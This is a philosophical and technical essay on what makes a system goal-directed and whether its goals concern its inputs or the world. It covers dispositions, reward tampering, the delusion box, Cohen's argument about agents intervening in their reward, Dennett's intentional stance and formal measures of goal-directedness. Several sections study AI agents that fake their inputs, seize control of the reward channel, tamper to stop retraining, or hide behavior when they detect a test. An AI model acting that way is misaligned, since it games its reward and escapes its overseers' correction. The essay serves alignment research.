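Definitions of goal-directedness based on reaching an outcome have trouble with failure. A homing missile that chases a decoy still has the aircraft as its goal, and scientists can search for a chemical element that doesn't exist. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby 2024) discusses the philosopher Israel Scheffler's example of a cat that crouches in front of a mousehole, though nothing ever comes out. The cat seems to be after a mouse, but its crouching would fit a hope of catching a bird equally well. Most people would see this as ordinary underdetermination, a gap in what the observer knows. The problem is worse for anyone who thinks that having a goal consists in a pattern of behavior, because nothing besides the behavior could make one of these the cat's real goal.

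The natural way to fix the definition is to include what the cat would have done. If a mouse had come out, the cat would have caught it, changing course as the mouse ran. This makes the definition *counterfactual*, meaning that it refers to situations that didn't occur. Philosophers have tried to define dispositions in the same way, such as by saying that a glass is fragile if and only if it would break if struck. Tugby's central point is that both kinds of definition face the same three kinds of counterexample.

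A *fink* removes a disposition at the moment a test would reveal it. The philosopher C. B. Martin, who introduced the term, imagined a live wire with a device that cuts the power as soon as a conductor touches it. The wire is live, but no current would flow if someone tested it. Similarly, if the cat's owner brought out salmon the moment a mouse appeared, the cat might lose interest in the mouse and not catch it, even though it had wanted a mouse until then.

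A *mask*, or antidote, leaves the disposition in place but blocks its effect. A glass wrapped in thick padding is still fragile, and a pile of uranium is still disposed to a runaway chain reaction when boron rods absorb the radiation. Tugby's example for goals is a bird of prey that keeps missing because its prey's unusual shadows disorient it. A test can itself act as a mask. If a language model detects a test and suppresses a behavior because of it, the evaluator will not see that behavior, even though the model would show it elsewhere.

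*Mimics* cause the opposite error, where something meets the definition but lacks the disposition or goal. The philosopher David Lewis described a styrofoam dish that isn't fragile but makes a noise when struck, and a neighbor who hates the noise enough to tear the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, so the simple definition wrongly counts it as fragile. Similarly, Scheffler's cat would have gone after a bowl of cream if one had appeared, but that doesn't show that it was crouching there for cream.

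Lewis proposed adding that the object must keep the internal property responsible for the disposition until the test is over. This deals with the salmon, which changes the cat's state of mind, but not with the shadows, which leave the bird as it was. Another idea is to require that there be no obstacles. Nobody could list every possible obstacle, and if an obstacle is simply anything that prevents the outcome, the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it, which is trivial. Tugby argues that other repairs are circular. A dog might paw at the door of a cave to get out, feel the freezing air when the door opens, and stay inside. We could say that it would have left if its goal had not changed, or if conditions had been ideal. But the first version uses the word "goal", which the definition is supposed to explain, and the second requires us to know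 the dog's goal before we can say which conditions are ideal.

### Whether goals reduce to something else

Tugby concludes that these definitions have the order of explanation backwards. The dog's goal of getting out explains why it would leave if the door opened, not the other way around. He therefore treats goal-directedness as a real and irreducible property of some systems. He suggests it may be a kind of *power*, a disposition that is directed at a result by its nature, whether or not that result comes about. A missile could then have the goal of hitting its target even if it misses. Behavior, including what a system would do in other circumstances, can be good evidence of a goal without being what the goal consists in. Tugby doesn't claim to have proved that a reductive definition is impossible, only that the repeated failures make the alternative worth exploring.

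Among other replies, those who want a reduction can drop the demand that the system succeed in every case. David Manley and Ryan Wasserman, whose account of dispositions Tugby calls one of the more promising, require the response only in a suitable proportion of cases. The cat would catch the mouse in most situations in which one came out, because an owner with salmon is rare. This suits experimenters, who can only sample situations. Defenders of the account still have to say which situations count and what proportion is enough, and critics have worried that this account is trivial too. It also does little about mimics, because the cat would go after cream in most situations as well.

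Tugby also asks what makes it true that a system would behave in a certain way, and suspects that any answer will mention its goals. Nobody can yet give a complete answer for a dog without mentioning goals, but it is easy for a thermostat: the metal strip that bends with temperature, the wiring and the furnace together make it true that the heat would come on if the room cooled. If the furnace is broken, the dial still shows what the thermostat is set to achieve. The philosopher Frederick Adams used the dial this way in 1979, saying it represents the goal. Tugby objects that a thermostat is too simple to represent anything, except as a metaphor. A reductionist can answer that the dial only has to set the value against which the mechanism measures its error, which anyone can check by turning the dial.

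*Agency as Internal Control* (2024) sets out McShea's field theory, which keeps persistence and plasticity as the signs of a goal but places the source of direction outside the system. When a beetle steers by polarized light, the light directs it, and the account needs no intentions in the beetle or anywhere else. A more deflationary reply is that in some cases of failure there is no fact about which goal the system had. Rajcic and Søgaard come close to this view when they argue that measures of goal-directedness show only how well a formal model fits a system. The drawback of this reply is that "was the cat after a mouse or a bird?" may have no answer, even for someone who knows everything about the cat.

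Tugby's account has its own difficulty with impossible goals. An inventor can spend a lifetime trying to build a perpetual motion machine, but it is unclear how anything could have a power to produce a result the laws of nature rule out. Tugby acknowledges the problem and leaves it open.

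## The view that the test shows whether a goal is about inputs or the world

Suppose an inventor is trying to build a wheel that turns without a power source, and a rival hides a battery in it. The inventor would see the wheel keep turning and go home happy, but nobody would conclude that he had only wanted to see a wheel turn. Yet people often draw that kind of conclusion about machines. They say a cleaning robot's goal is a clean image because it stops when its camera shows no dirt, even if there is dirt under the rug.

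This view has a reasonable argument behind it. The robot does the same thing when the floor changes but the picture doesn't, and it does something else when someone tapes a photograph over the lens, even though the floor is the same. The floor therefore affects the robot's behavior only through the picture. If a system's goal is whatever it works to bring about, and this robot stops as soon as it has the picture, then the picture looks like the goal. On this view, a system that can be satisfied by faked inputs has a proximal goal.

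### An apricot and a button

The way people train AI systems seems to support the argument. Arbital's *Environmental goals*, an article on a website about AI alignment and mathematics, gives the example of designers who want an AI to put one apricot on a plate. The AI receives video of the room and a reward signal from a person, who presses a button on seeing an apricot on the plate. As long as the button tracks apricots, learning to get the reward and learning to supply apricots come to the same thing. They come apart if the AI can do any of the following:

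- make cheap fake apricots that fool the person
- take control of the button
- change what the AI receives when someone presses the button
- take control of the reward channel directly

Arbital treats these as one problem. Training shapes the AI around a sensory event, but the designers wanted an apricot.

The article also describes a toy version, untested when the article was written. Let $E$ be 1 if there is an apricot on the plate and 0 if not, and let $R$ be the reward. In a first phase, the designers restrict the AI to a narrow range of actions, within which $R = E$. Then they widen the range, and some of the new actions produce $R = 1$ with less effort while $E = 0$. The article predicts that an AI trained by current methods would learn to take these easier actions.

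If it does, this would not show that the reward had been the AI's goal all along. The AI is still learning in the second phase, so its goal may have changed along with its policy. To find out which goal the first phase produced, an experimenter would have to stop training before widening the range of actions, and make sure the AI knew what the new actions did.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau (2011) work out what several idealized agents would do if they could fake their own inputs. Each agent considers every computable environment that fits its history and takes the action with the highest expected utility. The *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets the agent alter its inputs before receiving them. At each step, the world produces an observation $o^e$, the agent supplies a small program $d$, and the agent then receives $d(o^e)$. At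 the start, $d$ leaves observations unchanged.

The first of these agents gets its utility from the reward number in its latest observation, which is at most 1. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to the existence of a delusion box, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward it expects without using one. If there is a box, programming it to output a constant reward of 1 gives the maximum, so trying this is worth at least $P$. Not trying it is worth $\bar r$ if there is a box and at most 1 if there isn't. The agent will therefore use the box, at the latest, when

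$$P > P\bar r + (1 - P), \quad\text{which means}\quad P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

An agent that earns 0.5 on average by honest work will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. An agent that earns 0.9 may wait until it is 91% sure, because it has less to gain.

Two of the other agents also use the box. One aims to receive a certain string of observations, and the other aims to predict its next input. Both have to replace their observations with inputs that satisfy their goals, so they can no longer see the world. The reward agent only has to overwrite its reward, so it can still see everything else accurately. If its designers wanted clean floors, it can see that the floors are getting dirtier while it receives a reward of 1.

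The remaining agent seeks knowledge, which Ring and Orseau measure by how many possible environments its history has ruled out. With full knowledge of its environment, this agent won't use the box consistently, because it learns nothing new about the outside world from inputs it has written for itself. But its utility is also a function of its history of actions and inputs, so a goal can be defined on inputs without being satisfied by every faked input. Because the history includes the agent's actions, a utility function can treat a clean picture differently depending on whether the agent covered the lens to get it.

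*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) argues that designers can express any reward for an agent's beliefs as a reward for its history, because a belief state summarizes that history and cannot contain more information. For example, this applies to an agent meant to collect diamonds, which designers might reward according to its beliefs about where the diamonds are rather than its observations.

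Ring and Orseau also chose their agents' utility functions. Their arguments show what an agent with a simple goal about its inputs would do, but not that training gives agents such goals.

### Two models of where reward comes from

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent may come to treat the reward signal itself as its goal, even if its designers meant the signal as information about something else.

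Cohen explains the argument in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*. In his example, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 showing how good the world is. A camera films the display, software reads the number, and the agent receives it as reward. The agent has to learn what determines its reward. If nothing has ever come between the box and the camera, at least two models fit the agent's data equally well. In the *distal model*, the reward equals the number on the box, while in the *proximal model*, it equals the number the camera sees. Cohen took these terms from a philosophical puzzle called the problem of distal content.

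To tell the two models apart, the agent can write "1" on a piece of paper and hold it in front of the camera while the box shows 0.6. The distal model predicts a reward of 0.6 and the proximal model predicts 1. Because the software reads whatever the camera sees, the reward is 1, which refutes the distal model. No experiment can refute the proximal model in favor of the distal one, since the reward never depends on the box when the camera sees something else. An agent may therefore decide that its designers only wanted the reward to be sent, and Cohen and colleagues point out that nothing it could observe would prove this wrong.

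The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about the origin of its reward at least as well as a human would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information.
3. It does not start out finding the distal model far more plausible than the proximal one.
4. Experiments cost it little.
5. Some course of action open to it would give it lasting control of its reward.
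6. An advanced agent will probably beat a weaker opponent at any game it is possible to win.

Only the first four concern what the agent ends up pursuing. The other two concern how much harm it could do, and they lead to the conclusion that a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would probably be incompatible with human survival. The researchers also put forward this conclusion in an article for The Decoder.

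A small calculation shows how the middle assumptions interact. Suppose the agent gives the proximal model a probability of 0.01, honest work earns a reward of 0.6 per step, and the paper test takes one step, during which the agent earns nothing. If the proximal model is right, the agent can then use the paper to earn 1 on every later step, a gain of 0.4 per step. With $n$ steps left after the test, the expected gain is $0.01 \times 0.4 \times n$ and the agent forgoes 0.6, so the test is worthwhile if $n$ is more than 150. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would not run the test. If the agent gave the proximal model a probability of one in a billion, the test would be worthwhile only if $n$ were more than 1.5 billion.

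Cohen accepts that the argument fails in cases like these. He expects a chess program to find "I get reward when I win" far simpler than a model in which it runs on a computer on Earth that someone could interfere with, so it would never test the second model. He has designed a pessimistic agent that plans for the worst case among the models it finds plausible, and so avoids untried courses of action. Cohen and Hutter rely on the same preference for simple models in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that a goal-directed part of a program that imitates humans would not think of its actions as affecting the outside world, because it could explain all its experience without that complication. But an agent that does economically useful work has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the proximal model adds little complexity for it.

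The designers could try holding up the paper themselves during training and marking those rewards as mistakes. Cohen replies that the agent can adjust the proximal model to fit this data too, so that reward equals what the camera sees unless someone has marked it as a mistake. The adjustment makes the proximal model slightly more complicated but leaves the distal model unchanged, so enough demonstrations of different kinds might make the agent favor the distal model. Cohen says he would like people to investigate this.

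### Whether the agent wants the reward at all

The argument assumes that the agent is trying to maximize reward and only needs to find out where reward comes from. Alex Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* challenges this for a common family of training methods, which adjust a policy directly toward the actions that preceded high rewards. These methods use reward to change the policy, but the policy need not seek reward. Turner calls an agent a "reward optimizer" only if it gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. For example, a reward optimizer would take the reward for eating pizza and skip the pizza, while an agent that has come to like pizza would eat the pizza and skip the reward.

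*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* extends the challenge to agents that plan using a learned model of the world. The essay compares training to a demon that edits an agent's desires whenever reward differs from what the agent predicted. Suppose a child learns that eating candy predicts a reward of 1, and comes to want candy. Later the child learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. Candy already predicts it perfectly, so the prediction error is $1 - 1 = 0$ and the demon changes nothing. The child now knows about the brain signals but doesn't want them. Psychologists call a related effect in animals *blocking*.

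The same essay also gives reasons on the other side. Training may favor simple functions of sensory input over abstract concepts, which would make an AI more likely to want the reward signal. The essay also distinguishes wanting reward, other things equal, from wanting only reward, and describes the first as more likely. Its author wouldn't use a reward button to control a robot, but thinks the robot might or might not want to grab the button.

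Cohen has two main replies. First, an agent that plays a series of new video games has to learn during play what counts as success, so it must treat some observation, such as the score, as evidence about its goal, and it could interfere with that observation. Second, he doubts that an agent could get far more reward than any human without trying to. Critics answer that working out what would raise your reward is not the same as pursuing it. They give the example of a monk who believes a drug would feel better than any meditation but refuses it, partly because it would change what he cares about.

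Evolution also looks like a counterexample. Natural selection favored people who left descendants, yet few people aim at that directly. Cohen replies that evolution is slow and can test designs only in the real world, so it has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a good model of the world could simulate such cases in advance and train the agent on them. This is plausible, but it depends on training that includes cases where reward occurs without its usual cause, or the cause without reward. Without such cases, selecting for high reward does not favor an agent whose goal is the reward over one whose goal is its cause.

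The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Cohen says that "it believes reward comes from winning at chess" and "it just wants to win at chess" describe the same agent. The sides disagree about how often training will produce an agent so biased toward the distal goal that it never considers the sensor.

### Fooled or indifferent

The inventor with the battery in his machine was fooled and would be furious to find out, whereas Ring and Orseau's reward agent knew its reward was fake and took it anyway. A system that carries on after an undetected change might be either fooled or indifferent, and its behavior up to that point is the same in both cases.

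*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* discusses agents that calculate utility from their model of the world rather than directly from their inputs, as a way to stop them faking the inputs. Such an agent needs an accurate model. The paper gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol on the table for a hair dryer and may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. He wanted neither to be shot nor merely to see something that looked like a hair dryer.

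An experimenter can tell the two positions apart by offering the robot an informed choice. Suppose the robot knows that there is dirt on the floor, that it can get a clean picture either by vacuuming or by sliding a photograph over its lens, and that the photograph would leave the dirt in place. If both take ten minutes and nothing else depends on the choice, a robot with the floor goal will vacuum. A robot with the simple image goal has no reason to prefer vacuuming, and will use the photograph if it is quicker or lasts longer. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer describes the same kind of choice.

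The condition that nothing else depends on the choice is hard to meet. A robot with the image goal may leave its lens alone because it expects its owner to switch it off for tampering. Cohen expects advanced agents to avoid minor tampering because it would get them shut down, which makes it a poor way to secure reward over the long term. But a robot with the floor goal might take over its reward channel to stop anyone from training the goal out of it. A refusal to tamper under supervision is therefore weaker evidence of a distal goal than it seems, and tampering doesn't prove a proximal one.

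Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, raises another complication in a remark on the Arbital page. An agent trained not to interfere with its reward button may never do so, either because it has learned to care about apricots or because it has only learned to avoid one kind of interference of its own. Yudkowsky suggests considering what would happen if somebody else tampered with the button. An agent that cares about apricots should keep supplying them, while one that has only learned not to tamper with the button itself might do whatever the stranger rewards. This comparison is useful because both agents can know about the tampering, and neither has broken the rule it was trained on.

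### Powers's test for the controlled variable

Experimenters can also look for a goal without offering a choice between real and fake. The control theorist William Powers described a method in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973), which builds on the idea of feedback that the cyberneticians had used. He called it the test for the controlled variable. In outline, an experimenter does the following:

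1. Guess a variable that the system might be keeping steady.
2. Predict how far a disturbance would move the variable if nothing opposed it.
3. Apply the disturbance. If the variable moves as far as predicted, reject the guess.
4. If it moves much less, check that the system's own actions are opposing the disturbance.
5. Block the system's perception of the variable. If the resistance continues, the system is controlling something else. If the resistance ends, keep the guess.

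Powers liked to demonstrate the test with two rubber bands knotted together. A volunteer and the experimenter each hold one end, with the knot on a table between them. The volunteer has privately decided to keep the knot over a pencil mark.

The experimenter guesses that the volunteer is controlling the knot's position. If the bands are equally stiff and the volunteer's hand stays still, pulling the experimenter's end back by 10 centimeters should move the knot about 5 centimeters. Instead, the volunteer pulls back 10 centimeters the other way and the knot barely moves. But the volunteer might just be mirroring the experimenter's hand. To check, the experimenter replaces the band on their own side with one twice as stiff and again pulls back 10 centimeters. A volunteer who is mirroring the hand would pull back 10 centimeters and let the knot move about 3.3 centimeters, while one who is controlling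 the knot would pull back about 20 centimeters to keep it still. If the volunteer pulls back about 20, the experimenter then hides the knot behind a card. The knot now wanders when the experimenter pulls, which is consistent with the guess.

This is much better evidence than a single observation of the knot sitting on the mark, because the test uses disturbances the volunteer can detect and rules out rival guesses one by one. It still can't show whether the volunteer's goal is the knot itself or the sight of it. Suppose the experimenter slips in a prism that makes the knot appear $s$ centimeters to the right of where it is. If $q$ is the knot's real position and $p$ its apparent position, both measured from the mark, then

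$$p = q + s$$

The volunteer keeps $p$ at 0, so the real position becomes $q = -s$. A prism that shifts the image by 2 centimeters leaves the knot 2 centimeters to the left of the mark. The apparent position passes the test, but the real position fails because the volunteer moved the knot off the mark without any outside pull.

The test will favor the perceived variable over any distal one, because a system can correct only errors that it perceives. The blocking step has the same bias. A volunteer who cares only about the real knot has to stop correcting it when the card blocks the view, because no policy can respond to a change its inputs don't reveal. So when perception and reality differ, the test identifies the variable through which the system exercises control. It doesn't show that controlling that variable alone would satisfy the system's goal. If someone tells the volunteer about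 the prism and the volunteer moves the knot back to the real mark, the goal was the real knot.

Powers thought that behavior is the control of perception, but he counted highly abstract quantities, built up in levels from simpler ones, as perceptions. In that sense, a person's overall judgment that the knot is on the mark is a perception, and it changes when the person learns about the prism. A system that controls this kind of perception is hard to distinguish from one that acts on beliefs about the world.

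### What makes a goal about one thing rather than another

Even someone who knew everything a system would do might not be able to tell what its goal is about. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes that researchers separate the form of a goal representation from its meaning, a distinction borrowed from linguistics and logic. Philosophers of mind have argued for decades about where such meaning comes from. Many are *externalists*, who hold that it depends partly on a system's surroundings or history.

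The best-known argument comes from Hilary Putnam's "The Meaning of 'Meaning'" (1975). Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that is exactly like Earth except that the clear liquid in its lakes and taps has a different chemical structure, XYZ. In 1750, before anyone could tell the liquids apart, a man on Earth and his double on Twin Earth would have matched in every thought and movement that either could describe. Putnam held that the word "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O when the man on Earth used it and to XYZ when his double did. Other philosophers extended the conclusion to beliefs and desires, so that if someone swapped the two men's drinks, neither would get what he wanted, even though both would drink happily.

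That swap is an undetected change. Externalists agree that the men would behave the same, but still hold that their goals concern different liquids. So on their view, a system's unchanged behavior is not evidence against a distal goal.

In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Jerry Fodor tried to preserve something that the two men share, because he thought that psychology should explain behavior by what is in the head. He called it *narrow content*, as opposed to the *wide content* that depends on the surroundings. Narrow content works like a mathematical function that returns H₂O when given Earth as a context and XYZ when given Twin Earth. What the men share becomes a desire for some liquid in the world once each man's surroundings are specified. It is not a desire for a certain taste or look, so narrow content doesn't support the idea that a system fooled by fakes has a proximal goal.

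Lalor (1997), in *It Is What You Think*, reviews a worry that pushed philosophers toward narrow content. If two people with identical brains would make identical movements whatever their thoughts were about, then what a thought is about seems not to help explain behavior. Fred Dretske compared it to the fact that a brick came from Hoboken, which doesn't help explain why it broke a window. Lalor replies that the worry depends on describing behavior too narrowly. In an example in the style of Tyler Burge, a man wants briquets for his grill but doesn't know that they are compressed coal dust. He looks up a dealer in the phone book and relies on the dealer to know what briquets are. In a community where "briquets" named something else, he might make the same movements, but he would want, and buy, something different.

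On this account, behavior includes its objects, so the two men don't behave identically. Dretske gives a simpler case, in which one woman runs from a charging rhino and another runs to win an Olympic sprint. But an evaluator can't use this account to defend the test. To say that the robot "finished cleaning the floor" on Monday and "abandoned a dirty floor" on Tuesday, instead of just saying that it stopped both times, the evaluator would already have to know what the robot was trying to do.

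Daniel Dennett draws a more skeptical conclusion from a drinks machine in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). Its makers build it to accept US quarters, and it enters a certain internal state whenever it does. Someone then ships it to Panama, where it accepts quarter-balboas, which have the same size and weight. If its new owners chose it for that purpose, then accepting a quarter-balboa, which used to be a mistake, is now correct, and accepting a US quarter is now a mistake. The machine's insides and its response to each coin are unchanged. Dennett thinks there is no deeper fact about what the state "really" means beyond the function it serves, and that the same is true of human minds, which natural selection designed. If he is right, no test of the cleaning robot's reactions to pictures could settle whether it was detecting dirt or dark pixels unless the tester also considered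 what the robot was for.

Dretske wanted to settle such cases from the system's own abilities and history. In "Misrepresentation" (1986), he considered marine bacteria that contain tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets pull them toward magnetic north and therefore downward, away from oxygen-rich surface water that is toxic to them. A northern bacterium moved to the southern hemisphere swims up and dies. One description is that its magnet misrepresented the direction of safe water, which makes the content distal. Another is that the magnet correctly represented the local magnetic field and the bacterium was unlucky, which makes the content proximal. Both descriptions fit every movement the bacterium makes.

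Dretske argued that a creature needs more than one route to a condition before its internal state can be about the condition itself. An animal might detect a predator by its shape, smell or call, each of which triggers the same internal state and the same escape. The predator is present whenever that state occurs, even though any one cue may be missing. The state could still be about "this shape, this smell or this call", so Dretske added learning to the argument. If the animal can learn new cues, such as the silence of nearby birds, the list of cues keeps changing, while the predator remains what they have in common. The state then has a stable meaning only if it is about the predator.

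A defender of proximal content can make the list open-ended by adding "any input that the animal has come to associate with the others". That fits the facts but doesn't explain why the animal added these cues and no others. The obvious explanation is that these cues indicate predators. Dretske's proposal also suggests a more useful experiment on the cleaning robot than hiding dirt where it can't be found. Researchers could let the robot discover that a new sensor, such as a microphone that picks up the crunch of grit, reveals dirt that the camera misses. If the robot starts to clean wherever it hears grit, even when the camera image shows no dirt and nobody rewards it for doing so, the simple goal of a clean image no longer predicts its behavior.

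## The intentional-stance view and its numerical measures

If we assume the robot's goal is a clean floor and correctly predict that it will go after the grit it detects by sound, most people would call that success evidence of the goal. In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett makes the stronger claim that being reliably predictable in this way is all there is to having beliefs and desires.

### Prediction as the test of a goal

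Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. From the *physical stance*, we apply the laws of physics to its physical makeup. From the *design stance*, we assume that it will work as its makers intended, which is how most people know when an alarm clock will ring. If the clock is in conditions it wasn't designed for, such as being filled with liquid helium, we have to go back to physics. From the *intentional stance*, we work out what the thing ought to believe and want, given its situation, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants according to those beliefs.

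We can choose beliefs and desires to fit the behavior of any object. A lectern, for example, stays where it is, as we would expect if it believed it was at the center of the civilized world and wanted to remain there. Dennett excludes the lectern because we already knew it would stay put. With a chess program, we learn something new by using the stance. Most positions allow a great many legal moves, but perhaps only half a dozen have any merit, and the program will probably play one of those.

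Dennett made this idea of economy more precise in *Real Patterns* (1991). Listing every dot in a picture of 900 black or white dots takes 900 bits, but if the dots form five black bars with a few strays, describing the bars and listing the exceptions takes far fewer. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has found it. He also discusses the Game of Life, a grid whose cells switch on and off according to one simple rule, and imagines a huge configuration of cells that plays chess against itself. An observer could predict its moves by applying the rule to trillions of cells over hundreds of thousands of steps. Working out White's best move and predicting that the configuration will play it is much quicker, though riskier.

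On this view, goals are not just in the observer's mind. We can choose whether to adopt the intentional stance, but Dennett calls its success or failure "perfectly objective". He imagines Martians who can predict every human movement from physics alone. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they foresee each motion of his fingers but miss that countless other motions would have had the same effect on the market. Dennett accepts that two different sets of beliefs and desires might predict the same person about equally well. If nothing else predicts better, he thinks there is no further fact about which set is correct.

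In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett adds the condition that a goal must unify behavior that no single mechanical explanation covers. For example, an animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many different inputs. "It wants food" explains all of these cases, and no single chemical explanation covers just those cases. By this standard, a robot that only ever stops at clean pictures has no goal, because the rule "stop at clean pictures" already covers everything it does.

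### A mistaken belief and an unchanged goal

On Tuesday, when there is dirt under the rug, an observer using the intentional stance can keep the floor goal and attribute to the robot a false belief that the floor is clean. Dennett's first rule is to attribute the relevant truths that a system's experience has made available to it, and the robot has had no experience of the hidden dirt. He also asks for an account, made up mainly of true beliefs, of how a false belief arose. For example, a man who wrongly believes there is a snake on a barstool may correctly believe that he seems to see one and that he is sitting less than a yard from the stool. In the robot's case, the account is that its camera shows a clean floor and has usually been right. The observer predicts that the robot will stop, and it does, so the floor goal passes another test.

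The image goal has passed it too. If the robot has no arm and no other way to deal with hidden dirt, the two goals may predict its behavior equally well in every situation it could meet. Dennett would then say there is no fact about which goal it has. For a robot that would go back to the rug on Wednesday, there is such a fact, even if nobody ever lifts the rug, because the pattern includes what the robot would do.

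Dennett also explains how a system's states come to be about one thing rather than another. A simple thermostat's states could be about almost anything, because the same mechanism would regulate water level or speed if it were connected to a water tank or a train. The drinks machine shipped to Panama similarly accepts a different coin. Dennett imagines giving the thermostat an eye that can recognize shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold it is, and enough geography to conclude that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also has it choose its fuel, buy from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each addition rules out other jobs the device could do, until we can hardly imagine it doing anything except keeping a room warm. At that point, Dennett says, it has beliefs about heat and that room.

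Undetected changes are therefore indirect evidence of how specific a system's connections to the world are, because more specific connections require an experimenter to fake more. The simple thermostat could not detect a swap from a room to a water tank. For a robot with one camera, a rug is enough to hide a change. The elaborate thermostat would detect almost any swap, so an experimenter who wanted to leave its inputs unchanged would have to build a near-perfect copy of its surroundings.

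### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the choice between stances into a calculation. The observer has a record of a system's inputs $x$ and actions $y$, and two families of hypotheses. A *device* is a rule that takes inputs to actions. An *agent* is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually takes the best action for that goal. Averaging over the members of each family gives the probability of the recorded actions if the system is a device, $M_d(y \mid x)$, and if it is an agent, $M_g(y \mid x)$. If the observer starts with even odds, then

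$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

This amounts to asking which family compresses the behavior better, because a hypothesis that assigns probability $p$ to a record lets a sender encode that record in about $\log_2(1/p)$ bits. In the ideal version, a device that takes $\ell$ bits to describe starts with a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so devices with longer descriptions get less weight.

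Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. They compared two families of explanations for its path. Devices react only to the cell in front of them and their own last move, while agents have the whole map and the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The table gives their results converted to bits, and the family with the smaller number explains the path better.

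| Path | As a device | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 26 | 54 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 26 | 16 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 121 | 104 |
| Toward magenta, then off to green | 93 | 44 |
| 100 random moves | 204 | 208 |

A difference of 10 bits, as for the straight path, corresponds to odds of roughly 1,000 to 1. The clumsy trip to the blue balloon is still classified as an agent's because the balloon is hard to reach by accident. The path that changes direction is classified as an agent's only because the researchers allowed agents to switch goals. When agents could not switch goals, the agent description took 133 bits, which was longer than the device description. The result therefore depends on which goals and rules the observer considered.

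It also depends on how the observer measures simplicity. A planner is itself a program, so with unlimited computing time, anyone can describe an agent as a device by adding a planning program of fixed length. Orseau and colleagues suggest a measure of simplicity that also penalizes long computations, so the planner's running time counts against such a description. They place the thermostat on the borderline, since "heat when it's too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network in AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, is a clearer case. It can play Go well by merely reacting to the board, without searching ahead, but "it wants to win at Go" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights.

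An undetected change in the environment does not alter the record of inputs and actions, so it does not affect the device score. It can affect the agent score, because the observer needs a model of the environment to work out which actions were best. Suppose the triangle takes eight steps down a corridor to a balloon, with one best move out of four at each step. Averaged over all error rates, the goal of reaching that balloon gives this walk a probability of 1/9. Now suppose someone had secretly moved the balloon to the other end of the corridor. If the observer uses the true map, every step was a mistake, and the probability falls to $\frac{1}{9} \times \left(\frac{1}{3}\right)^8$, about 6,600 times lower. If the observer uses the map that the triangle had reason to believe, the probability is still 1/9. The formula can be used with either map, but only using the map the triangle had reason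 to believe follows Dennett.

### Goals in an imagined environment

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, build the second choice into their definitions. They study *as-if agency*, asking when we can consistently treat a system as if it were an agent, without deciding whether it really is one.

The central idea is the *teleo-environment*, an imaginary environment that takes in the system's actions and returns sensor readings, along with a success signal that the system doesn't receive. It represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it is trying to do. A teleo-environment is a permissible description of the system if no other policy would have a higher probability of achieving success at least once in it. This definition doesn't refer to the actual environment, so hiding dirt under a rug doesn't change which descriptions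 are permissible. The robot can still be described as believing that the floor is clean and wanting it to be.

McGregor and colleagues prove that if a teleo-environment is permissible now, an updated version of it will be permissible after the next action and sensor reading. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must also reason as if it had not yet succeeded. In their example, an agent either succeeds on its first step and enters a place X, or fails and enters a place Y, and it cannot tell the two apart. Action A brings success in X, and action B brings success in Y. Even if the agent has a 90% chance of being in X, it should choose B, because it still needs to succeed only if it is in Y. But an observer who saw it choose B might well conclude that it believed it was in Y, because the action fits both combinations of belief and goal.

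McGregor and colleagues assume that the theorist knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, including those that disclose a change. An experimenter who has seen only some sequences would have to disclose changes to learn how the system responds to the others.

Even complete knowledge of a policy leaves many permissible descriptions of it. McGregor and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal one for some teleo-environment. For any such policy, they can use a world in which the system loses all chance of success as soon as it departs from that policy. The lectern example raises the same problem, and they acknowledge as a limitation that their framework cannot rank natural descriptions above contrived ones.

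### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better a goal predicts a system's decisions than random guessing does. They call the answer *maximum entropy goal-directedness*, or MEG. For a policy $\pi$ and a utility function $U$, which gives each outcome a number, it is

$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi^* \in \Pi_U} \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^*(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log \frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

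The terms have these meanings:

- $D$ is one of the system's decisions, and the sum runs over all of them.
- $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is everything that the decision can depend on, such as the system's inputs.
- $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of available actions, so the second logarithm is the score of someone who guesses at random.
- $\Pi_U$ is a set of model policies. For each average utility that some policy can attain, it contains the most random policy that attains it. Each model thus assumes as little as possible about the system beyond how well it does.
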